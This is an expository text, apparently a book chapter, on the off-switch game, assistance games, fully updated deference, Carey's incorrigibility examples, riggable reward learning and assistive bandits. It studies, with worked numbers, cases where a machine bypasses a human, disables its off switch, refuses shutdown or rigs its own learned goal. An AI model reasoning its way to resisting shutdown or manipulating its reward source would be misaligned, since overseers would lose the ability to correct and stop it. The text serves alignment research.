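Acting at once stands for any way of bypassing the human, including disabling the off switch. Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U. The machine's incentive to defer is the value of asking minus the value of its best alternative:

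$$\Delta=E[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{E[U],0\}=\min\bigl\{E[-U(1-\pi(U))],\;E[U\pi(U)]\bigr\}.$$

The first term in the last pair of braces is what the machine gains by asking instead of acting at once, and the second is what it gains by asking instead of switching itself off.

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The formula then becomes

$$\Delta=\min\bigl\{E[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0),\;E[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0)\bigr\}.$$

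By Theorem 1, the gain from asking is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the machine asks, the payoff is U or 0, whichever is larger. This is always at least as good as acting or switching off, so the average payoff is too. If U could be positive or negative, asking is strictly better than acting in some cases and strictly better than switching off in others.

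Booking Ana's trip without asking her is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the machine asks and Ana is rational, she takes the good trips and refuses the bad ones, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The incentive to defer is 4, the expected loss that Ana prevents by refusing bad trips. This is Good's theorem again, with her decision as the free observation.

The incentive to ask shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that she would enjoy the trip, booking at once is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9. If it is certain, the two are worth the same. A machine that could learn everything about her wishes in some other way would therefore lose its reason to ask.

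### Uncertainty without a link to the human

Uncertainty alone does not make a machine defer. Suppose a second machine has the same probabilities for its own payoff, +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. But its payoff now depends on a number stored inside the machine, which Ana has never seen and doesn't care about. She still decides whether it may act, and she says yes with probability p for reasons of her own. Asking is then worth

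$$pE[U]+(1-p)\times 0=2p,$$

which is never more than the 2 the machine gets by acting at once. If its average payoff were negative, it would do best to switch itself off, and asking still wouldn't help.

The two machines are equally unsure of their utility functions. They differ only in the likelihood, because Ana's answer is evidence about the first machine's payoff but not the second's. Like the diner who has no chance to taste the dish, the second machine behaves as if it were certain of its average utility function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that, for such a machine, a human who presses the switch is no different from a bolt of lightning, since neither is evidence about its payoff.

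### When the human makes mistakes

If Ana knows what she wants but decides by tossing a coin, asking is worth ½ × 2 = 1, and the machine should book the trip at once. If she gives the right answer with probability r, asking is worth 6r − 4(1 − r) = 10r − 4. This is more than 2, the value of booking at once, when r is above 0.6, so she has to be right more often than the machine would be by booking the trip.

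Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether something has gone wrong, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

They also analyse a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Her probability of allowing the action is

$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

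where a larger β means noisier choices. If β is 10, Ana is right about her trip 73% of the time, so asking is worth about 3.3 and the machine should ask. If the trip were worth only 1 or −1 to her, she would be right about 52% of the time, and it should book without asking. On this model, the machine leaves the important decisions to her and makes the trivial ones itself.

Theorem 2 covers beliefs about U that follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to defer is then

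$$\Delta=\sigma^2E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C),$$

where π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more willing to allow the action as its value rises, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is large when the machine is uncertain and her decisions respond to U. The second is the expected cost of being overruled by someone whose decisions are unrelated to U.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a machine is most useful when it is exactly as uncertain about a person's preferences as the evidence warrants. A machine made more uncertain than that defers more but is less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. A machine with no idea what Ana likes, for example, would have no basis for suggesting one trip over another.

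### Two later versions of the game

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) replace the normal distribution and the noise formula with a more general account. They represent a fallible human as a perfectly rational player with a random utility function. With some probability she maximises her true utility, and otherwise she minimises it. The machine therefore can't observe two random variables, the value of the action and the human's type.

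Five numbers then settle what the machine should do. Let p be the probability that the action is good, e₊ its average value when it is good and e₋ its average value when it is bad. Let r₊ and r₋ be the probabilities that the human decides correctly in those two cases. Asking is worth

$$p\,r_+e_++(1-p)(1-r_-)\,e_-,$$

and acting at once is better than asking exactly when

$$p(1-r_+)\,e_++(1-p)\,r_-e_->0.$$

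The machine should bypass the human only if the good actions she would wrongly stop are worth more than the harm she would rightly prevent. Suppose a machine could book Ana a trip that has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 10% chance of being worth −50, and that she judges correctly 80% of the time in either case. Booking without asking is the right choice 90% of the time, but its expected value is 4, while asking her first has an expected value of 6.2 because she would stop most of the bad trips.

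Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find it counterintuitive to model a fallible person as someone who minimises her utility. This is a fair complaint about the psychology, but it doesn't affect the calculation, because when there are only two options, choosing the wrong one minimises utility. Their more important criticism is that the machine in the 2017 model never learns anything about the human's preferences before it has to act.

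In their own model, she first sends the machine comparisons, such as that she prefers one amount of butter in a risotto to another. The machine uses these to form a probability distribution over her possible utility functions. It then proposes a new recipe and chooses whether to use it at once, ask her or keep the old one. Her comparisons and her final decision may both contain random errors. If she makes no errors and the machine is uncertain, asking is always optimal. If she does make errors, asking is never optimal when the machine is certain, and when it is uncertain, whether asking is optimal depends on the numbers. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for a machine to defer to a fallible human, but it is not sufficient.

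Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the machine received 30 noisy comparisons. Machines that kept a probability distribution over utility functions sometimes asked the human, while a machine that kept only its best estimate never did. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models that give only point predictions, as standard neural networks do. The simulation illustrates their theorem but adds little evidence for it, because a machine with a single estimate treats that estimate as certain and so has no reason to ask. The simulation also leaves out machines that ask because a rule requires it.

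Because the human and the machine share a payoff, the human generally has no reason to send misleading comparisons, unlike Ana when she was selling her piano. But the human may find questions annoying. In the original booking example, the machine should ask a rational Ana only if the question lowers her payoff by less than 4. A machine that is certain won't ask if the question lowers her payoff at all. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who want to keep control of the off switch not to penalise the machine for communicating with them.

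A designer could also make obedience part of the goal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by the same three researchers, proposes that an instruction to shut down take strict priority over every other task. The machine would then rank any act that evades the instruction below any act that obeys it, however valuable the task. Its deference would not depend on how uncertain it is or how often the human is wrong. However, if it maximised expected utility, it would also give up any amount of useful work for the slightest reduction in its chance of disobeying.

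### When the human and the machine see different things

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, a machine has written code to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and the machine knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs.

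| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always asks, the human learns nothing about the code and should say yes only if she has version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Here a machine that shares the human's payoff should sometimes act without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational. If it could tell her which code it had written, she could make every decision correctly, and the average would be 2.

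This example treats her preferences as known, so they play no part in the machine's reason for not asking. The human and the machine each hold part of the evidence about a common value, like the bidders who had each tasted one of two bottles, but unlike the bidders, they want the same outcome. Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer if its observations add nothing to hers, and that it never needs to defer if her observations add nothing to its own.

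Between these extremes, telling the human more can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three equally likely versions, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the machine should always ask, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the machine should run code A at once and ask only about code B, for an average payoff of 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it always asked. Under this policy, she can infer from being asked that the machine has code B, which is when knowing whether she has version 1.0 or 1.1 is most useful.

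A machine can also defer less when it has less information or can send more messages. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one possible message makes a machine that always asks almost never ask. These games show that this can happen, but not how often it would. In all of these games, more information or communication never lowers the best average payoff the human and machine can achieve together. But if the human ignores what she could infer from the machine's decision to ask, giving her more information can make both worse off. A bidder makes a similar mistake by ignoring what winning implies about the prize.

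### What if people have no single utility function?

All these models assume that the human has a utility function for the machine to be uncertain about. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) rejects this assumption, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes. If some pairs have no correct ranking, then no utility function fully represents what people value, and the machine is assigning probabilities only to functions that are at least partly wrong.

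One response is to give the machine several utility functions and let it reject an option only if another is better overall according to all of them. Benavoli and colleagues show that asking a rational human is then never worse in this sense than acting or doing nothing. But this guarantee is weaker than Theorem 1. Suppose a machine that moderates a website knows that removing a post would be worth 10 for users' safety and −10 for free expression. Neither removing the post nor leaving it up is better on both counts. The machine may ask, but it may also remove the post without asking. This weakening is unsurprising, because the result is based on the same inequality as Good's theorem, which also fails for agents with imprecise desires.

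Spizzirri argues that keeping several utility functions only postpones the problem. When the machine acts, it must weigh the values implicitly, choose arbitrarily or ask a human every time, which is impractical at scale. This objection is serious for a machine that moderates thousands of posts an hour. It matters less in the off-switch game, where the designer wants the machine to ask.

Incomparable values can also make a person look unreliable. Developers often train language models by having people choose the better of two answers, with no option to say that they can't compare them. As Benavoli and colleagues point out, someone who can't compare two answers may choose differently when she sees the same pair again, and the machine will treat this as error. If the booking machine concluded from such reversals that Ana was right only 55% of the time, asking her would be worth 1.5 and it would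 book the trip without doing so. Letting people report that they can't choose would avoid this mistake, though someone may also waver because she hasn't yet found out what she likes.

Spizzirri also objects that no record of choices, even consistent ones, can show what ought to happen. A choice may express a moral conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding. Assistance games assume, rather than derive from behaviour, that the human's preferences are what count. They also assume a model of her mistakes, which they use to infer her preferences from her choices. Both assumptions need a defence that behavioural data can't provide. They are easier to defend for a machine that books trips than for one that acts on its own across many areas of life, and Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification of values is often adequate for limited tools that people supervise.

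## How long does an uncertain machine defer?

The booking machine could find out whether Ana would enjoy a trip only by letting her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation of the off-switch game. A machine with another source of information might have reason to keep running, use that source, and then decide itself. So whether uncertainty makes a machine *corrigible*, meaning it lets people correct it or switch it off, depends on what it expects to learn and how well it will interpret the evidence.

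### Learning before deferring

*Problem of fully updated deference*, on the AI safety reference site Arbital, turns this limitation into a general objection. The argument is associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the argument, a machine considers three candidate utility functions equally likely to be the true one. It also has a rule of evidence, which gives the likelihood of each observation under each candidate.

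In a simple numerical example of the argument, each candidate function has an option worth 10 if that candidate is true and 0 if it isn't. A compromise is worth 4 whichever is true. If the machine switches itself off, people will pursue their own aims, which according to the machine's rule fit the true function fairly well, so the result will be worth 6. The machine could also keep running, study people until it has a chance r of identifying the true function, and then act on its conclusion.

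| Option | Three candidates left | Two candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Guess one and act on it | 3.3 | 5 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 |
| Switch off and leave it to people | 6 | 6 |
| Learn first, then act | 10r | 10r |

If the machine must choose now, it should switch itself off, even though it could do better than people if it knew the true function. Suppose it starts acting on the first candidate and sees people coming to stop it. It concludes that the first candidate is wrong. Guessing between the other two is then worth 5, so it should still let them switch it off. Write U₂ and U₃ for the remaining candidates, c for the machine's best option on its current beliefs, and h₂ and h₃ for what people would do if each candidate were true. The machine defers when

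$$\tfrac12U_2(c)+\tfrac12U_3(c)<\tfrac12U_2(h_2)+\tfrac12U_3(h_3).$$

An uncertain machine has reason to defer only if its candidate utility functions are hard to satisfy together. If one candidate counts only paperclips and the other only staples, making half of each may be better on average than anything people would do. A wider range of candidates usually makes compromise less attractive, which strengthens the case for deferring.

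The last row of the table is the problem, because learning first is better than switching off whenever 10r is above 6, which means whenever r is above 0.6. If r is 0.9, learning first is worth 9. The machine therefore has a reason to keep running today even if it only expects to get the evidence later. If learning reduces the payoff by k, the threshold for r rises to (6 + k)/10.

Deferring was worth 6 because people know something the machine doesn't, but that also makes them worth learning from. Garber and colleagues prove that in their version of the off-switch game, if the human can tell the machine everything she has observed, the two can do as well as possible by leaving the whole decision to the machine.

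### Two attempted repairs

The machine defers only because it thinks people will act differently depending on which candidate is true. Making it believe that it can't observe which candidate is true would remove that reason. If people's actions were unrelated to the true function, leaving the decision to them would be worth no more than the best option the machine could choose without knowing that function. In the example with three candidates, that option is the compromise, which is worth 4, so the machine would have no reason to switch off. If people's actions are related to the true function, the machine can learn about it by watching them.

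The other repair is to suppose that people would do much the same thing under every candidate, which makes their behaviour uninformative. Leaving the decision to them could then be worth 6 only if a single course of action were worth 6 on average across the candidates. The machine could probably find a compromise at least as good, so it would again have no reason to defer.

These replies are compatible with an intermediate case in which people can act on their values but can't easily explain or display them. In that case, r may stay below 0.6, and the machine will defer. So the argument is strongest for a machine that is very good at inferring what people want.

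### Where the belief ends

Once the machine has collected all the evidence it reasonably can, it can average over any remaining uncertainty, as Ana did when she had no chance to taste the dish. This leaves a single utility function, T. Arbital concludes that a sufficiently capable machine will then be about as corrigible as one given T as a fixed goal from the start. The initial uncertainty therefore gives no lasting protection if T is far from what people want, and a wrong rule of evidence acts like a wrong fixed goal. The machine also has a reason to keep its rule, because a corrected rule would lead to a function other than T.

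Without knowing T in advance, the machine can foresee that it will learn which candidate is true and then do better by that candidate's standard than people would. A Bayesian cannot expect her probabilities to move in a particular direction, so the three candidates remain equally likely until new evidence arrives. The machine may act cautiously in the meantime, since a mistake could be hard to undo.

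Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem using a machine that considers only three possibilities for what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. They actually want none of these, although they do have a favourite colour. If the machine couldn't find out which colour that was, it might let them switch it off, expecting them to fill the world with things of the right colour. But it can ask them, and if they answer "red", it makes red paperclips. Their answer rules out blue paperclips and yellow staples, but it can't show the machine that they don't want paperclips, because red paperclips are the only possibility left.

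To remain corrigible, such a machine would have to treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that its reasoning will go wrong even after it accounts for the attempt. Arbital compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor tells you that whichever of two cities you choose will be the wrong one. It offers the comparison as a direction for research, not as a solution.

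### Errors that evidence cannot correct

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an ordinary programming error can produce such a machine. A human recommends an action, and the machine decides whether to follow the recommendation. A safe action is worth 1 to her, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. She knows θ, but the machine doesn't. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, in which case the machine values the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

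A machine without the error follows her advice and earns her 1.5 on average. A faulty machine always takes the risky action, because it estimates that the action is worth at least 2. That gives her either 2 or −50. Leaving aside her occasional slips, the 10% chance of an error reduces her overall average to −1.05.

Suppose she can tell the machine to switch off after it has chosen the risky action but before it does any damage. Switching off is worth 0, and under the faulty machine's reward function it is never the best choice. The machine assumes that she gives the best instruction at least 99% of the time and otherwise chooses at random, so it treats her instruction as a slip, learns nothing about θ from it, and carries on. If the programmers had hard-coded the machine to obey this one instruction, she could recommend the safe action and then tell it to switch off. She would get 1 from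 a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

In another of Carey's examples, the human repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but the machine's model treats them as the same action. The machine therefore predicts her choice correctly every time, yet always performs the worse action when it acts itself. Smitha Milli and colleagues had proposed a safeguard in which a machine first obeys for a trial period and takes over only if its model has predicted the human's instructions accurately. Carey's machine passes this test because the test can't detect a distinction that the model leaves out.

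Milli and colleagues proved that a machine never lowers the expected reward by departing from instructions if it has the right probabilities for θ. Carey's machines don't meet that condition, and more evidence doesn't necessarily help them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the disagreement as being about whether treating shutdown as evidence about the machine's reward is a feature or a bug. Doing so is useful if the machine interprets the evidence correctly, but people most need an off switch when the machine interprets it incorrectly.

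Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the machine is badly wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also separates safety from the main task. It argues that no single reward function can meet a standard list of requirements for corrigibility across a broad class of decision problems. It therefore puts several safety rewards strictly ahead of the task reward, much as Benavoli and colleagues did with the instruction to shut down. Designers would still have to specify the safety rewards correctly.

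### Is uncertainty to blame?

A machine like the one in the table may not harm anyone by refusing to be switched off. Suppose one of its three candidate utility functions is people's real one and its rule of evidence is correct. Then its calculation that learning first is worth 9 and switching off is worth 6 is also correct for people, and they would be making a mistake if they switched it off. The argument shows a danger only if the machine has ruled out the true function or misreads the evidence.

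Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives his real reasons for doubting the approach in a comment on Michael Cohen's *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*. He says it is hard to guarantee that the candidate utility functions include the true one. It is also hard to choose the likelihoods, because no fact about the world determines how an observation bears on a utility function. Shah thinks that if both problems were solved, the machine would be "aligned but not corrigible", meaning that it would do what people want but wouldn't let them switch it off.

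A more capable machine would probably make fewer mistakes about people if the mistakes were about facts it could check. But it wouldn't recognise an error in its rule of evidence, because it uses that rule to judge what it has got wrong. Evidence also can't correct the assumption that people have a single utility function, an assumption Spizzirri rejects.

The remaining dispute is about what uncertainty was supposed to achieve. Corrigibility is attractive because it might keep people safe even if designers can't write down a rule that reliably leads to people's real values. If they could, they would have little need for an off switch. The argument shows that uncertainty can't provide this safety once the machine has learned all it can, but it may still help before then. If that point is far off, people may have time to improve the machine's model of their values and mistakes. The machine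 might also learn that people want to be able to switch it off. T would then include that wish, and the machine would stay corrigible after it had finished learning.

In an exchange with Yudkowsky published on Astral Codex Ten, Stuart Russell, one of the designers of the off-switch game, argued that "keep observing" is itself an action the machine can propose. If observing is certain to be harmless, nobody has a reason to object. If it might do harm, the machine should ask first. Yudkowsky replied that the machine will stop investigating when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which may be long before it is certain. Because the machine can foresee that point, he argued, it already has a reason to avoid being shut down. Russell's answer is convincing if people's objections remain informative to the machine, but not if the machine expects to learn the same thing without letting them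 decide.

Russell also argued that even if the machine's candidates left out the true utility function, one that was 0.1% different would probably serve people far better than their own efforts. He counted a function as 0.1% different if maximising it would still give people at least 99.9% of what they could have had. A function can agree with people's values on 999 options out of 1,000 and still fall far short of that standard, because the machine may choose the thousandth. Yudkowsky expects any rule that anyone can now state to fail in some such way. According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of people that nothing can correct.

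### Does uncertainty keep a machine asking?

However uncertain a machine is, it has no reason to investigate if it expects to learn nothing more about its utility function. Cohen therefore suggests that anyone who expects uncertainty to make a machine cautious should look at its expected information gain instead. This measures how far the machine expects its probabilities to move over the next m steps:

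$$G_t=E\!\left[\sum_\theta p_{t+m}(\theta)\log\frac{p_{t+m}(\theta)}{p_t(\theta)}\right].$$

The machine with three equally likely candidates can expect to gain at most 1.58 bits of information in total. When people's attempt to stop it rules out the first candidate, it gains 0.58 bits, leaving 1 bit. Cohen notes that the expected gain falls to zero over time. He first wrote that it does so "pretty fast", but Shah pointed out that the theorem Cohen cited shows only that the gain approaches zero, not how fast. Cohen then suggested that the total gain over all time is finite. A finite total still doesn't determine how fast the gain falls, because the machine could learn in rare bursts.

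Information gain also differs from the value of information, which depends on whether the information could change the agent's choice. Suppose cake is worth 8 to an agent if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 if he didn't. In Arbital's *Moral uncertainty*, such an agent has a motive to look into the history. But if the only alternative to cake is worth 5, the agent will choose cake whatever it finds, so it has no reason to investigate. If the alternative is worth 9, the answer determines which option it chooses.

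Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives further reasons why an uncertain machine may not defer. In one example, a machine is considering booking a hotel for Alice. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be any number between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking first is worth 40.5 if she answers correctly and the machine hears her correctly. If the machine confuses yes and no with probability q, asking is worth 40.5 − 41q, so it should book without asking whenever q is above about 1.2%. When a machine is already confident, a small amount of noise is enough to remove its reason to ask.

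Neth also questions whether machines will meet the conditions of Good's theorem. Designers may want a machine to give extra weight to the worst case, and such a machine can rationally avoid free information because it might be misleading. A machine may also doubt that it will update its beliefs correctly, since exact Bayesian updating is too hard to compute in general. This doubt matters less if Alice's answer controls the off switch directly, because her decision takes effect whatever the machine believes. The doubt matters more for a machine that plans to interpret people's behavior and then decide for itself, so it also weakens the case for learning first.

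### Discovering a goal or choosing one

So far, θ has been a fixed fact that the machine may or may not discover. But a machine that learns its goal while pursuing it may be able to affect what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give two conditions meant to rule this out. Let h be a complete history of the machine's actions and observations, R a reward function and μ a possible environment. The learning rule is *uninfluenceable* if there are probabilities P(R | μ), which don't depend on what the machine does, such that

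$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

The environment then settles how likely each reward function is, and the machine's history is only evidence about the environment.

The weaker condition concerns averages. A rule is *unriggable* if, after any history so far, the average reward function the machine expects to end up with is the same whatever policy π it follows. At the start, this means that

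$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

is the same for every π. Every uninfluenceable rule is unriggable, but the reverse isn't always true.

Their main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent which career is right and adopts the answer as its goal. Becoming a banker is worth 10 if the goal is to be a banker, but becoming a doctor is worth only 1 if the goal is to be a doctor. Whether the child is learning anything depends on how the parents would answer.

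| What the child believes about the parents | The child's learning rule |
|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable |

In the first case, the parents' shared view is a fact about the world that the child can discover by asking either of them. In the last case, the child chooses its own goal by choosing whom to ask. It will ask the mother even if doing so lowers its reward by 1 whichever career it ends up with, because it would still get 9 rather than 1. So it accepts a certain loss under both reward functions to get the easier one.

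In the middle case, the child can't make either answer more likely, but if the parents disagree, its goal still depends on whom it asks. In a simulation of this case, the father was closer, so the agent learned to ask him and expected a reward of 5.2. If the mother's answer was correct, its actual average reward was only 2.45. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable rule leads to the same best behaviour as some uninfluenceable rule, possibly with a larger set of environments. But the uninfluenceable rule may track an odd fact. For this child, when both parents would say banker, that rule uses a reward function equal to one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's.

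A riggable rule can also make an agent refuse to learn. Suppose both parents will say doctor and the child knows this, but its rule gives each career equal weight until it asks. Without asking, it can become a banker and count this as worth ½ × 10 = 5. If it asks, its goal will be to become a doctor, which is worth only 1, so it doesn't ask. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because asking changes the reward function the child will use, while the observations in Good's theorem change only beliefs. The simulation deducted a little for each step, so the agent counted its reward as 4.9, but by the correct function it was −0.1.

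One fix is to define the goal by what would have happened under some default policy. The child could aim for the career its mother would have named if it had gone straight to her. It can then use what it already knows about her answer, and asking the father instead doesn't change the goal. In the simulation with two parents who would both say doctor, an agent with this rule became a doctor at once and earned 0.9.

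But an uninfluenceable rule can still depend on the wrong fact. A machine told to maximise whatever reward function someone wrote down an hour ago can't influence that goal, but will pursue it even if the person made a sign error. People would want to correct the rule, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers must settle much of it before they see what the machine learns from it.

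## Helping a person who is still learning what she wants

In an assistance game, the human knows her own payoff parameter and the machine has to learn it from her. In practice, the human often doesn't know it either. If Ana has never eaten chilli, an assistant that orders her dinners can't simply learn from her requests whether she likes it, because some of them will be guesses or experiments.

### What a choice normally reveals

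Inverse reinforcement learning usually treats a person as *noisily rational*, meaning that she chooses better options more often but sometimes makes mistakes. In a common version, she chooses option a with probability

$$P(a\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{u_\theta(a)/\beta}}{\sum_{a'}e^{u_\theta(a')/\beta}},$$

where a larger β means noisier choices, as in the off-switch game. The observer uses this probability as the likelihood and updates its beliefs about θ by Bayes' rule. The formula assumes that the person knows what each option is worth to her, so that her mistakes are only slips in choosing.

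Suppose Ana has two dinners ahead of her and a 40% chance of liking chilli. As before, the spicy dish is worth 10 or −6 and the mild one 1, so she orders the spicy dish tonight to find out whether she likes it. The assistant also starts with a 40% probability that she likes chilli. If β is 5, the formula implies that she would order the spicy dish 86% of the time if she liked chilli and 20% of the time if she didn't. The assistant therefore raises its probability to 74%. But she would have ordered the spicy dish tonight whether or not she liked chilli, so her order is no evidence of her taste.

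Her order tomorrow will settle whether she likes chilli. If she switches to the mild dish, she has discovered that she dislikes it, but the assistant using the standard formula would still put the chance that she likes it at 34%.

### An assistant that never sees the reward

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study how an assistant can help someone in Ana's position. A *multi-armed bandit* is a problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among options, or arms, whose average rewards she doesn't know. In their version, a lottery first draws θ, which determines how rewarding each option is. Neither the human nor the assistant sees θ. Each round then has three steps:

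1. The human suggests an option, based on the options chosen so far and the rewards she received.
2. The assistant, which has seen her suggestions and the options chosen but none of the rewards, chooses an option. It may ignore her suggestion.
3. The human sees which option the assistant chose and receives the reward.

The assistant tries to minimise her *regret*, the total reward she loses by not having the best option every time. If μ* is the average reward of the best option and μ_{a_t} that of the option chosen in round t, the regret after T rounds is

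$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu^*-\mu_{a_t}).$$

Helping someone who already knows her values is easy. If her suggestions are independent from round to round and she suggests the best option most often, the assistant can choose whatever she has suggested most often so far. Let f* be how often she suggests the best option and f_i how often she suggests option i. Her expected regret is then at most

$$\sum_{i\ne *}\frac{\mu^*-\mu_i}{(\sqrt{f^*}-\sqrt{f_i})^2},$$

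however long they continue. With two dishes and a person who asks for the better one 90% of the time, the limit is 2.5 times the difference in value between the dishes.

Helping a learner is at least as hard as playing an ordinary bandit, because the assistant has no more information about θ than a player who sees every reward. In an ordinary bandit, every strategy has expected regret that, for some values of θ, grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. Some strategies achieve this rate, and if Ana uses one, the assistant can also achieve it by ordering whatever she asks for.

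### How the assistant can lock in a mistake

The rule that works well for someone who knows her values can fail badly for someone who is still learning them. Suppose Ana knows that she enjoys the stew 45% of the time. She would enjoy the curry 80% of the time, but she initially considers every rate equally likely, so her estimate for the curry is 50%. She always asks for the dish with the higher estimate, which means she starts with the curry.

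Ana's first curry has a one in five chance of disappointing her. If it does, her estimate for the curry falls to 1/3, and she asks for the stew from then on. If the assistant orders the dish she has requested most often, breaking ties in favor of her latest request, it will order the stew too, and she will never learn how much she would have enjoyed the curry. Ana would have made the same mistake on her own, but the assistant treats each new request for stew as further evidence that she prefers it.

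An assistant that understands she is learning can correct this by ordering the curry now and then, whatever she asks for. Her estimate of the curry will eventually become accurate, and she will start asking for it. Chan and colleagues prove that an assistant can drive average regret per round to zero in this way if the person most often suggests the option with the best record so far. The assistant must never stop experimenting entirely, but it can experiment in a shrinking share of the rounds.

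### Win-stay, lose-shift

Suppose Ana instead follows a rule called *win-stay, lose-shift*. She asks for the same dish again if she enjoyed her last dinner, and for another if she didn't. With the same two dishes, she would eat the stew at about 27% of her dinners no matter how long she continued, so her regret would grow in proportion to the number of dinners.

Yet this rule makes her very easy to help, because the assistant can tell whether she enjoyed each dinner by comparing it with her next request. In the following example, the assistant initially considers every rate of enjoyment equally likely for both dishes.

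| Dinner | Ana asks for | The assistant infers | The assistant orders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | curry | nothing yet | curry | she enjoys it |
| 2 | curry | she enjoyed dinner 1 | curry | she enjoys it |
| 3 | curry | she enjoyed dinner 2 | curry | she doesn't enjoy it |
| 4 | stew | she didn't enjoy dinner 3 | curry | she doesn't enjoy it |
| 5 | stew | she didn't enjoy dinner 4 | stew | she enjoys it |
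| 6 | stew | she enjoyed dinner 5 | stew | she enjoys it |

At dinner 4, the assistant overrules her and orders curry. She has enjoyed two curries out of three, so it estimates her chance of enjoying the next at 3/5, compared with 1/2 for the untried stew. She doesn't enjoy the fourth curry, which lowers its estimate to 1/2, and the assistant then orders the stew because there is more to learn about it. An optimal player who saw every reward would have made the same orders over six dinners.

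Chan and colleagues prove that this works in general when each reward is either 0 or 1. Since the assistant can reconstruct every reward in time for its next choice, it can carry out any bandit strategy, including the optimal one. Ana could even ask for curry after every good dinner and stew after every bad one, whatever she wanted to eat, and the assistant could do just as well. In practice it would be simpler to let her rate her dinners, so the result matters most for assistants that get no ratings and have to rely on what people choose.

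How well an assistant can help a person depends on how much her suggestions reveal about what is best for her. If the assistant must choose the best of N options with an error probability of at most f, her suggestions must carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which option is best. With four options and a maximum error rate of 10%, the minimum is 0.8 bits.

### When the assistant assumes the wrong rule

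Chan and colleagues tested these results on simulated people choosing among four options for 50 rounds. Each option gave a reward of 1 or 0, and its probability of giving 1 was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They trained a neural network to assist each kind of person, then tested it on that kind and on the others. The table shows how much reward the assistant added over the 50 rounds.

| How the person learns | Assistant assumes the correct rule | Assistant assumes "mostly greedy" | Assistant assumes she knows her values |
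|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy: picks the best record so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling: picks each option with the probability that it is best | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit: favours options she is unsure about | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index: near-optimal without help | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

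With help, the person following win-stay, lose-shift had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided learner. But an assistant that assumed people knew their values did more harm than good for four of the five kinds of learner. For three of the five, after five choices it estimated the rewards less accurately than if it had observed nothing.

An assistant that knows the person is learning may still fail to help her if it assumes the wrong learning rule. The mostly greedy person benefited only when the assistant assumed her actual learning rule. But an assistant trained on her still helped the other three imperfect learners, so the right rule may not always be necessary.

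In another version, the assistant had to choose each round whether to act itself or let the simulated person act. It learned to try all the options first so that she could find out what they were like, then let her choose for a while, and finally take over and choose what seemed to be her favourite. When she already knew her values, the assistant skipped the first stage.

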